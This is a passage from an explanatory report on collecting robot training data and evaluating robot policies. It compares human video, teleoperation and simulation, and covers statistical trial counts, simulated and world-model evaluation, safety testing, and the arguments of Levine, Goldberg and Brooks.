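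Human video is still much easier to collect than teleoperation data. It requires no robot, and people can wear a camera while doing their usual work. EgoScale's recordings come from 9,869 places, including flower shops, electronics repair shops and bakeries, where installing a robot for teleoperation would make little sense. With 5,000 people each recording 40 hours a week, a company could collect a million hours in five weeks. People also work faster with their own hands than through a robot. For DreamZero, people recorded 72 demonstrations in 12 minutes, while the same number took 20 minutes by teleoperation.

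A company that trains robots on human video needs fewer robots and operators, but it has to pay many people to record their work or use video that somebody else has paid for. Nvidia has published about a quarter of the human video used to train GR00T 2, which helps competitors that can't afford to record their own.

EgoScale shows that a small amount of robot data also remains necessary. The team recorded people and a robot doing 344 similar tasks in matching scenes, about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After training on these recordings and more than 20,000 hours of human video, the model needed only one robot demonstration and 100 human ones to fold a shirt in 88% of attempts and unscrew a bottle cap in 55%. It failed when either the matched recordings or the human video was left out. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human recordings make robot data go much further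 but don't replace it.

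## Testing robots in simulation

Every robot policy needs testing as well as training, and both take up robot time. The tests usually run on a real robot, and a person resets the objects after each attempt. A training run can save dozens of versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and the team has to compare them to find out whether a new dataset or design helped. Using computing power to run these tests in simulation could therefore save a lot of robot time, even if simulation never produced a useful training example.

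### How many trials a comparison takes

Suppose one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 75%. The difference is worth having, but luck can easily hide it in a small test. The number of trials needed per policy is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding one that does (its power). For 70% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 trials per policy. Larger differences take far fewer. *Physical AI* gives 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%.

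*DreamDojo* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia world model, reports real-world trials in which a robot packed fruit for about 80 seconds at a time. If resetting the table takes another minute, 1,250 trials would take 49 hours. Comparing two policies, with 1,250 trials of each, would take 97 hours, or about two and a half working weeks for one person and one robot. Repeating the comparison for each of 50 tasks would take more than two years.

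Robotics teams rarely run that many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 per task on real robots and 200 in simulation. It also quotes the institute's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". With 50 trials per policy, a test can reliably distinguish a policy that succeeds 70% of the time from a better one only if the better one succeeds at least 91% of the time. Many real-robot results for synthetic data come from 20 or 30 trials, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

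Better statistics can somewhat reduce the number of trials needed. A sequential test checks the results as they come in and stops once the difference is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines sequential testing with graded scores, which contain more information than a yes or no. In one case in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 18 graded trials established a difference that would have taken 80 yes-or-no trials. But, as with DreamZero, a higher progress score doesn't necessarily mean more finished jobs. For yes-or-no results, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) finds that so many trials are needed mainly because the outcomes are random, so better tests can't eliminate most of the trials.

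### Checking a simulated test against reality

To find out whether simulation can replace these trials, researchers run the same policies in both worlds and compare the scores. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the simulated scores rise in a straight line with the real ones.

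The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulation misranks policies. For each policy, researchers find every other policy that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference between their real success rates and its own. They then average these differences over all the policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to the MMRV.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on a real robot, and 40%, 30% and 20% of the time in simulation. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, both perfect scores, even though the simulation halves every success rate. Swapping the last two simulated scores lowers the correlation to 0.5 and raises the MMRV to 0.13.

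A high correlation is also weaker evidence when it comes from only a few policies. With three policies, r would exceed 0.9 about one time in seven even if the simulated and real scores were unrelated. A high correlation is easier to get when the policies range from terrible to excellent than when they perform similarly, but teams most need help choosing between similar policies.

### Rebuilding a real scene

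One way to test a policy without a robot is to copy the real scene into a physics simulator. *POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that starts with a two- to five-minute video of a room. Gaussian splatting makes the simulated camera images look real, and the software adds a solid surface that objects can rest on and hit. A generative model makes 3D objects from photos. Isaac Sim computes the physics, and the user arranges the objects and defines what counts as success. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

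The team ran five policies in six scenes, with 20 real trials of each policy per scene. The average correlation was 0.83. By contrast, on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that doesn't copy real scenes, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, even though some performed well on the real robot and others poorly.

PolaRiS needs an extra step to work this well. The policies reacted to small visual errors, such as missing shadows between objects, so the researchers briefly trained each one on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. They tested the adapted copies in simulation and the original policies on the robot. Without the adaptation, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately.

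*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids that step. The team, mostly from Nvidia, built software that reconstructs a scene from one video, estimates each object's mass and friction, and adds working joints to things like drawers. It takes about five minutes per object. The researchers tested five policies on four tasks and three policies on three harder ones, and found an average correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018. PolaRiS's correlation was more than 0.59 lower, but the researchers ran it without the adaptation it was designed to use.

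SimFoundry predicted how the policies would rank much better than it predicted their success rates. In an example on Nvidia's *SimFoundry* page, DreamZero succeeded in 28% of simulated trials and 16% of real ones. The software is also limited to tabletop scenes.

World Labs makes the most ambitious claims. Its system, built by SceniX, a company it acquired, uses the same reconstructed scenes for training and testing. World Labs ran each checkpoint through 2,000 simulated and 100 real trials of one task, in which a two-armed robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. Half the trials used cube positions outside the training range. World Labs reports that the checkpoints ranked in the same order in simulated and real trials, and that the robot failed in similar places in both. In September 2026 the company announced that it was joining AMD, Nvidia's competitor in AI chips, according to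 its *Research & Insights*.

At a success rate of 70%, 1,000 simulated trials estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for 50 real trials. The simulated ranking may therefore look precise, but the real trials can confirm only large differences in success rate.

### Running a policy inside a world model

A world model can do the same job without a 3D copy of the room. It generates the camera images that should follow the policy's actions, the policy responds to them, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

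*DreamDojo* tested whether scores from generated videos match real scores, using checkpoints of one GR00T N1.5 policy. The robot had to put five pieces of fruit in a bag, in 20 arrangements. The correlation between generated and real scores was 0.995, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors, was 0.003. The match was very close, but the results come from a single task, and Nvidia had trained the world model on the same robot dataset as the policy. People also had to watch and score the generated videos.

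A faster version of DreamDojo generates 10.8 frames per second on one H100 GPU, which is about real time for video at 10 frames per second. At that speed, 1,250 trials of 80 seconds would take about 26 GPU-hours. One GPU is not much faster than one robot, but nobody has to reset the fruit between trials, and a company can run a hundred GPUs at once.

Google DeepMind ran a broader test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The researchers adapted the video model Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and compared eight checkpoints on five tasks, with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the checkpoints accurately. They then used an image editor to add toys, change the background or replace the object the robot had to move, and made the same changes in the real world. For one policy, the correlation between predicted and real results across the altered conditions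 was 0.86. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and extra toys the least.

| Test | Simulator | Policies | Tasks | Correlation | Simulated success rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues | Physics | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | Not closely matched to real ones |
| Ranawaka and colleagues | Physics | 5 or 3 per task | 7 | 0.911 | 28% instead of 16% in one example |
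| *DreamDojo* | World model | Checkpoints of one policy | 1 | 0.995 | Often too high |
| Google DeepMind | World model | 8 checkpoints | 5 | 0.86 for one policy in altered scenes | Too low |

The highest correlation in the table comes from the narrowest test. When Jain and colleagues tested the open world model Ctrl-World in varied scenes, it often invented things while the robot handled objects. Its MMRV was 0.23, which makes it nearly useless for choosing between good policies. The simulations are also short. Google DeepMind's episodes lasted eight seconds, while Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* describes a model, developed with Nvidia as a partner, that can run for up to 30 seconds.

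### What RoboArena and MolmoSpaces measure

Public leaderboards also rank policies. RoboArena does this with real robots, so it provides a check on all these simulators. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, set it up at seven universities that own the same DROID robot arm. An evaluator chooses any scene and task, runs two policies from matching starting positions without knowing which is which, and records which was better. The simplest version of the ranking assumes that

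P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

and finds the ability scores θ that best explain all the results. The researchers' own version also allows for some tasks being harder than others.

To check the method, evaluators ran all seven policies on every task they had chosen, 4,284 trials in total. The ranking from 612 paired comparisons was closer to the full results than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

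A high RoboArena ranking is good evidence that a policy handles unfamiliar rooms and tasks better than its competitors. It doesn't show how often the policy succeeds, since the best of several bad policies would still rank first. Evaluators often gave two policies the same score for progress but preferred the one that moved more quickly or confidently. Cosmos 3's first place came from only 20 comparisons, so it mainly shows that Nvidia's policy was among the leaders at the time. Several of RoboArena's authors work at Nvidia, but blind testing makes it hard for any company to favor its own policy.

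*MolmoSpaces* (2026) describes a benchmark from the developers of MolmoBot that tests policies entirely in simulation. Its eight basic tasks include picking things up, opening drawers and finding an object in a house. A robot passes the picking test by lifting an object only one centimeter, and the opening test by opening a drawer or cabinet only 15% of the way. For picking, the simulation scores had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real RoboArena trials. The evidence for opening and closing is weaker because fewer real trials were available.

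The score can depend on details that have little to do with manual skill. When the instructions used wording common in the DROID dataset, π0 came within 1% of its successor π0.5, but with other wording the gap was 14%. Covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2%. Simulation is good for finding such weaknesses because researchers can change one thing and leave everything else the same, which RoboArena's free choice of tasks makes difficult. But ranking first on MolmoSpaces would show only that a policy is the best at short, simple tasks in that simulator, and a small lead might depend on the wording of the instructions.

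### Why testing needs less accuracy than training

Testing is a stronger part of Nvidia's case than generating training data. A policy trained on simulated data learns the simulation's errors, but a test that gives the wrong success rates can still show which policy is best if its errors affect all the policies about equally. When Jain and colleagues changed the mass and friction of their simulated objects by up to 20%, every policy did worse, but the correlation between simulated and real performance stayed at 0.76 or higher.

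Simulator errors are also less of a problem in testing than in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit them. In the studies that compared simulated and real scores, the policies had learned from recordings, so they couldn't have learned to exploit errors in the physics. The results therefore don't show that simulated scores are a fair measure of policies that practiced in the same simulator. If one policy learned to exploit the simulator's friction and another didn't, testing both there would unfairly favor the first. This is a particular risk for World Labs, which wants to train and test robots in the same reconstructed worlds.

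A milder form of the problem arises whenever a team picks the best of many candidates by simulated score. The top scorer among 100 checkpoints is probably good, but it may also be the one that best suits the simulator's lighting or physics. Some policies transfer to simulation better than others. In PolaRiS, one policy scored much lower in simulation than its real performance would suggest, which the researchers think may be because its base model hadn't learned from robot data. Running more simulated trials reduces the effect of luck but not this bias.

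It makes sense to reject most checkpoints in simulation and test only the best few on real robots. If a team has 20 checkpoints and the simulator can reliably eliminate 17, the team saves 85% of the robot time. The remaining trials also show whether the simulator is still accurate, since its errors may affect each new kind of policy differently. Even a company that trains entirely on teleoperation data could save a lot of robot time this way.

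World models still need robot recordings before they can be used for testing. Nvidia first trained DreamDojo on the fruit-packing data, and Google DeepMind used a large robotics dataset to adapt Veo. Somebody therefore has to operate a new robot before it can be tested this way.

### Safety and rare failures

Ranking policies correctly isn't enough to establish safety, because the better of two policies may still be far too dangerous. A customer needs to know whether a robot will hurt somebody once in a thousand jobs or once in a million, and such low rates are hard to measure with real trials. According to *Physical AI*, a robot that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials may still have a true success rate as low as 83%. World Labs reports that robots ran for an hour without help on each of five tasks, including threading cables and moving test tubes. If each attempt took 30 seconds, that would be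 120 successes in a row on each task, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of one in 40.

A robot would have to complete about 300,000 attempts without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. At the speed of the fruit-packing trials, including resets, this would take one robot more than five years of 40-hour weeks. Simulation could do it in days, but the result would depend on the simulator producing rare failures as often as they really happen. For example, if a cable catches on the gripper once in 10,000 real attempts, but the simulator doesn't model how cables twist, the robot could complete a million simulated attempts without the cable catching.

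World models have the same problem, though it is less obvious. *DreamDojo* attributes its inflated success rates to difficulty generating subtle failures, presumably such as a fruit slowly slipping from the gripper. Google DeepMind's model predicts too few successes and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere. These errors would make an estimate of how often a robot causes an accident unreliable, though not necessarily a ranking.

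Simulation is more useful for finding dangers than for measuring how likely they are. Google DeepMind generated scenes containing hazards and looked for unsafe behavior. When told to quickly grab a red block, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. It also obeyed an instruction to close a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers then recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

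That is valuable because nobody should have to put a hand in front of an untested robot to discover a problem. But the researchers give examples rather than a rate, so the experiment doesn't show how many dangers the model missed. Engineers can safely confirm a hazard found in simulation and fix the policy, but if a test finds no hazard, either the robot is safe or the simulator may be unable to produce the accident.

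## The case for collecting real robot data

Simulated training and testing both depend on how well the simulation matches reality. In 2025, three well-known roboticists gave different reasons for doubting that any substitute for robot recordings would match reality well enough. Companies that collect large amounts of real data have since built impressive robots, but the largest of these datasets come from people rather than robots, so they only partly support the roboticists' view.

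### Levine on substitute data

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, made the most general argument in his essay "Sporks of AGI" (2025). A spork combines a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either. Levine uses the word for three substitutes for recordings of a robot at work: simulation, videos of people, and recordings made with hand-held grippers.

A robot trained on videos of people benefits only from clips that meet three conditions. First, the movement must also work on the robot. A clip of someone rolling a pen between their fingers won't help a robot with a two-fingered gripper. Second, the clip must show behavior the robot needs, and people never demonstrate what to do when a gripper's motor stalls. Third, the model must treat the clip and the robot's own camera images as the same kind of situation. If it can tell them apart, it may learn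 one way of acting for human hands and another for grippers.

Levine expects fewer video clips to be suitable for training robots as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing them from real robot data. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by editing out the human hands, but this also removes information the robot could have used. Levine therefore wants real robot data as the foundation, with substitutes as a supplement.

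Experiments that mixed simulated and real data partly support him. Adding real demonstrations seemed to hurt Yang and colleagues' policy, possibly because the policy had learned two separate skills. But Lei and colleagues' policies transferred skills best when they still distinguished simulated from real data, so a model apparently needs only to respond similarly to similar situations. Dyna Robotics also found that its robots kept improving as it increased human video in training from 1,000 hours to a million, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking overlap.

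One reader commented under Levine's essay that its conclusion is close to a tautology, since the best thing to train on is obviously the thing itself. Using Levine's own tennis example, the reader argued that a player can build most of the skill through drills before facing strong opponents. The practical problem is how many real matches the player still needs.

Levine continued to emphasize real-world data after Nvidia's conference. In a May podcast interview, introduced by Heater (2026) in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, he explains why the next phase of robotics depends on collecting the right real-world data and learning from it efficiently.

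### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to measure the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset at the time contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in a little under a year. At that rate, Goldberg writes, robots will have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

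He doesn't show how he got the first figure, but it is easy to check. A person who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 175 million tokens a year, assuming four tokens for every three words.

100,000 years × 175 million tokens per year = 17.5 trillion tokens

That is consistent with Potter's figure of tens of trillions of tokens for the largest language models, although Goldberg's total also includes images. But reading time is an arbitrary measure. If each second of robot video counts as 30 examples instead, a year of recordings contains about 950 million, and the gap shrinks to about 18,000 to one.

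The calculation also assumes that people will keep collecting robot data at the 2025 rate. Potter cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If robot data grew that fast, one year of recordings would become 100,000 years' worth after 16.6 doublings, which would take a little over eight years.

Collection has in fact grown faster than that, at least if recordings of people count.

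| Dataset | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldberg's target | 877 million | 100,000 |
| Largest teleoperation dataset in mid-2025 | about 9,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia's teleoperation for GR00T 2 | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Package-sorting robots from Ambi Robotics | 193,000 | 22 |
| Nvidia's human video for GR00T 2 | 403,000 | 46 |
| Generalist's recordings for GEN-1 | over 500,000 | 57 |
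| Dyna's human video for Dyna-2 | over 1 million | 114 |

Goldberg wants video combined with a robot's motion commands, and most of the growth doesn't meet that standard. Nvidia's teleoperation data covers less than three years.

Recording the full 100,000 years would take about 420,000 people one year of full-time work, or 42,000 people ten years. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $17.5 billion, which is a lot for a robotics startup but possible for a large technology company. Ai2 spent $2 to $5 per hour of simulated robot data, so simulating the same amount would cost roughly $2 billion to $4 billion. Simulation would be only four to ten times cheaper, and Ai2's data covers just a few skills.

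Goldberg considered simulation and web video as ways to close the gap. He accepted that simulation works for robots that walk or fly but called it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, a third of his target, but he didn't expect software to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future.

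Results since then have weakened both objections. MolmoBot trained entirely in simulation and could then pick up and place real objects. EgoScale and Dyna-2 showed that robots can learn from human video without precise data on finger movements. However, their video came from cameras that people wore, which shows hands much more clearly than a typical YouTube clip.

The Robot Report contrasts Goldberg's view with the forecasts of Huang and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who expect humanoids to work as surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. Goldberg repeated his warning two months before GTC in the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) and again emphasized handling objects.

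### Robots that collect data while they work

Goldberg wants companies to build robots that are useful now and save the data the robots produce. The obstacle, as Skild AI's Pathak described it, is that nobody deploys a robot until it is useful.

Goldberg proposes what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. A company divides the job into modules and uses learning only where it helps. For example, a neural network might choose where to grip a package, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and plans a collision-free path. Engineers can test and fix each module separately. Goldberg calls the resulting cycle a data flywheel: the robot becomes reliable enough to sell, its recordings improve the learned parts, and the company expands to a related skill.

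Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, makes machines that sort packages. They work without an operator, but a few times an hour they drop a package and a person helps. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. Ambi used this data to develop a machine that stacks packages, which is a very different job.

Ten thousand robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in ten years, so a successful robot industry could close Goldberg's gap without anyone steering robots just to collect data. But the data would be repetitive. After sorting a hundred million packages, a robot would probably learn very little about sorting from one more, and nothing about folding laundry, much as MimicGen's extra variations of the same ten recordings added little. Goldberg acknowledges that industrial robots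 do monotonous work, so he suggests starting with jobs where at least the objects vary.

Driving is his other example. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves in several US cities, and a remote operator gives guidance when a car encounters something unfamiliar. Each request for guidance also marks a recording that the developers should study, so the fleet both records rare cases and helps developers find them.

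A larger fleet can record rare situations much faster. If a dangerous situation occurs once per million kilometers and a developer wants 1,000 recordings of it, the cars have to drive a billion kilometers. That takes more than four and a half years with 2,000 robotaxis each covering 300 km a day, but only 25 days for a carmaker that can record from a million customers' cars each driving 40 km a day. A developer can't learn how often the situation occurs, or how other drivers behave in it, by adding computing power. Re-rendering can produce more training data from each recording, as Ren and colleagues showed, but that also favors the carmaker with more recordings.

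### Brooks and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. His criticism applies to video of people and to most teleoperation, so collecting more of either wouldn't solve the problem he describes. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, and now works at a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with humanoid makers for customers.

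His main evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In another, after an anesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure sensors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which a camera would probably miss.

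Brooks also argues that when learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text, engineers had first converted the raw signal into a form that preserved what people need. Speech recognition splits sound into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of decades of work on telephones. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so a company that trains on video leaves touch out. Tesla, for example, has had workers fold shirts while wearing rigs with five cameras.

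The match experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the woman did light the match. Touch at the fingertips made her faster but wasn't essential. But unlike a robot trained on video, she had learned to handle matches with normal hands, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and in the rest of her fingers.

Robots have also learned some delicate tasks from human video since Brooks wrote, such as EgoScale's work with a syringe and Dyna-2's with a lockbox. Both fall far short of Brooks's standard, which includes hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. In February 2026, he still dismissed general-purpose humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. He expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to be more than ten years from profitable use.

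If Brooks is right, companies need different recordings. He points to MIT researchers who attached a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the resistance at their joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record the contact. This method produces much less data than handing out head-mounted cameras, but it captures some of what Brooks considers missing.

Simulation might help here too, though Brooks doesn't discuss it. A physics simulator already calculates contact forces, so it can produce touch readings for every simulated grasp, which ordinary video can't. But the readings will be only as accurate as the simulated contact, and simulators are weakest at modeling contact.

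### What half a million hours did for Generalist

The best evidence for large-scale collection comes from Generalist, an American company that develops robot models. It gives people a pair of wearable pincers that record images and small movements while they work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls them "data hands". Wearers work at close to normal speed and can feel resistance through the device, which teleoperators often can't.

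In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. One heading in the announcement reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", the opposite of what Huang told his audience four months later.

Generalist trained GEN-0 on different amounts of this data, then trained each version further on 16 groups of tasks. The error in predicting the next action followed a power law:

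L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fitted for each group of tasks. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, so the error keeps falling but by less each time. Success on real robots also rose with the amount of data, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which version they were running.

More data helped only when the model was large enough. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist also found that the quality and variety of the recordings mattered more than their volume, so methods that make huge numbers of near-copies may help less than the amount of data suggests.

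Generalist introduced GEN-1 in April 2026 with over 500,000 hours of recordings. The initial training included no robot data. The model then needed about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | GEN-0 without the recordings | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

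The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence for real data, because it compares the same model with and without the recordings. The rise to 99% has several possible causes, since GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but Generalist also changed the algorithms and used reinforcement learning. The robot packed blocks 1,800 times in a row, which implies a failure rate well below 1% on that task. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's π0. However, Generalist chose the tasks and says others it tried didn't reach 99%.

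These results create a problem for both sides. Nvidia assumes that real data will always be scarce, yet Generalist collected 57 years of it and reached high success rates without simulation. But Generalist used hand-held grippers, which Levine counts as a substitute for real robot data. By his definition, GEN-1 learned almost everything from substitute data and needed only an hour of real robot data per task. Calling any recording made outside a computer "real" hides this difference.

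Generalist sells access to its models, starting with a small group of partners. Dotson (2026), in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation*, reported its latest funding in June. Nvidia's venture arm is also an investor, according to the research firm Sacra, so Nvidia would profit if the data collectors turned out to be right.

### Teaching a task with one demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a model that can learn a short task from a single demonstration without further training. GEN-1.5 keeps 30 seconds of images and movements in its memory. An operator inserts a 3- to 12-second recording into that memory, such as one of a person unscrewing a jar with hand-held grippers. The robot then tries to do the same with a jar in a different position.

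Generalist's model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten tasks, such as opening zippers and taking money out of a wallet. After brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. This training changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, so Generalist thinks it mostly draws on skills the model already has. In another test, the company taught a robot to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a dustpan. The robot lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl, which none of the demonstrations had shown.

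Li Yuan (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Ted Xiao, who previously worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called learning from one demonstration a "holy grail" of robotics and GEN-1.5 the best result so far. Still, a robot that fails to open a jar four times in ten isn't ready for work.

The demonstration can come from a simulator, which is the most relevant result for Nvidia's claim. GEN-1.5 never trained on simulated data, but a real robot could watch a simulated demonstration and then do the task with objects of different sizes in different positions. Generalist says this works for some tasks but gives no success rate. If it works widely, simulated demonstrations could be useful even when their physics is poor. The demonstration only has to show the robot what to do, because the model has already learned from real recordings how objects behave when a gripper touches them.

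### Physical Intelligence's cycle of failure and collection

Levine's company uses more data from robots than Generalist does. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, learns from demonstrations, robots' own attempts, including failures, and data that doesn't come from robots. The training data includes labels for how well each attempt went, so the model can learn from a bad one without learning to copy it. This is useful because much teleoperation data otherwise goes to waste, as Potter notes.

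Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model can combine skills it learned separately. It operated unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. Data from one robot therefore helped another, which eases the problem of data islands. The model is fairly small, with about 5 billion parameters. The company credits its training method rather than the network's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

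In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence, which doesn't sell robots, announced a test version of a service that lets customers upload their own recordings, adapt a model to them and run the model over the internet. In earlier projects, partners ran into problems such as an inside-out garment or a part that landed in the wrong position. The remedy was much the same each time: collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

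Nvidia tries to generate rare situations before the robot meets them, while Physical Intelligence's customers wait for a failure and then record more data. Waiting works well when the robot drops a washer, but it is a bad way to find out what the robot does when a child runs in front of it. Simulation has a clear advantage in such cases.

One early user of the service, Actor, runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, which makes two-armed robots, took four days to get one of them to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. But Physical Intelligence gave no success rates for these jobs and noted that some users had trouble with their internet connections.

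Levine expects robots to improve through use in what he calls a self-improvement flywheel, and his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030, according to *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Goldberg wants the same flywheel, but he relies on conventional engineering to get robots into work, while Levine relies on a general model. The flywheel has yet to pay off financially. Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company was in talks in October at a valuation of about $20 billion but had no revenue.

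### The case for building virtual worlds instead

Collecting robot data by teleoperation is expensive. Potter considers cost probably the method's biggest drawback and describes factories full of people who do nothing but steer robots through tasks.

Ranjay Krishna, who leads the Ai2 team behind MolmoBot, sees this as a reason to change the approach. Most researchers try to reduce the sim-to-real gap by adding real data. Krishna's team bet that the gap shrinks with enough variety in the simulated rooms, objects and camera positions (AI News, 2026). In its announcement, quoted in The AI Economy's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI*, Ai2 calls designing better virtual worlds "a problem we can scale with compute and open infrastructure", which is very close to the argument that "compute is data".

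MolmoBot's success supports Krishna's conclusion more than it supports his explanation. Varied camera positions probably helped, but adding environments and kinds of objects did little to improve the real robot's performance in Ai2's tests.

Ai2 also prefers simulation because it gives more researchers access to robot data, whichever kind of data works better. Google DeepMind's operators took 17 months to record the 130,000 episodes for an earlier robot model, RT-1. Few universities can afford that, and companies with the money often keep their recordings private. Ai2 published its simulated data, the software that generates it and the finished models, so anyone with enough computing power can check or extend the work. Nvidia's published human video also makes real data more accessible, but a researcher who wants a new kind of recording still has to find people to make it.

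The RAI Institute, a robotics research organization, falls between the two sides. It considers simulation most successful for initial training, before developers adapt the model with data that closely matches the robot and task. Generalist does the reverse with GEN-1.5, using recordings for initial training and sometimes simulation to show the task. Both approaches may work, but nobody has compared them with the same robot and budget.

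### What the two sides disagree about

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Goldberg thinks simulated contact is too inaccurate for robots to learn to handle objects, while Krishna thinks enough variety can make up for the errors. MolmoBot has largely settled this in Krishna's favor for picking up and placing rigid objects. The question is still open for cloth and tight-fitting parts, though the planned trials of AlphaNIST's policy on a physical board should help settle it for tight-fitting parts.

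Researchers could also test Levine's prediction that better models gain less from substitutes by training models of increasing size on the same mixture of simulated and real data, then measuring how much the simulated data improves performance on a real robot. Results with human video so far point against his prediction, but results with simulated data might differ. To test Brooks's argument, researchers could train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, including touch readings for only one, and compare them on tasks like lighting a match.

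Other disputes are only about how much robot data a developer needs: one hour per task, thousands of hours, or 100,000 years. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real data, Nvidia starts most of its methods from real recordings, and Goldberg agrees that simulation works for walking. Nvidia also recorded 23,500 hours of teleoperation for GR00T 2, which suggests it doesn't think computing power can replace robot data altogether.

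The answer depends partly on how many mistakes a customer will accept. GEN-1 packs a phone in 15.5 seconds, or about 230 phones an hour, so a 99% success rate means two or three mistakes an hour. Ambi's sorting machines drop packages about that often, and customers still use them because a person can pick up the package. At MolmoBot's success rate of 79.2%, the same packing job would produce 48 mistakes an hour, and somebody would have to stand next to the robot all day. For a surgical robot, even one mistake an hour would be too many.

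## What the strategy means for compute demand

Synthetic data replaces some spending on robot operators' wages with spending on computing. Nvidia's strategy uses computing power to simulate physics, generate video, filter the results, train the policy, test it and run it on the robot. Several research teams have published how many GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) one of these steps took, which is enough to estimate roughly what those steps cost.

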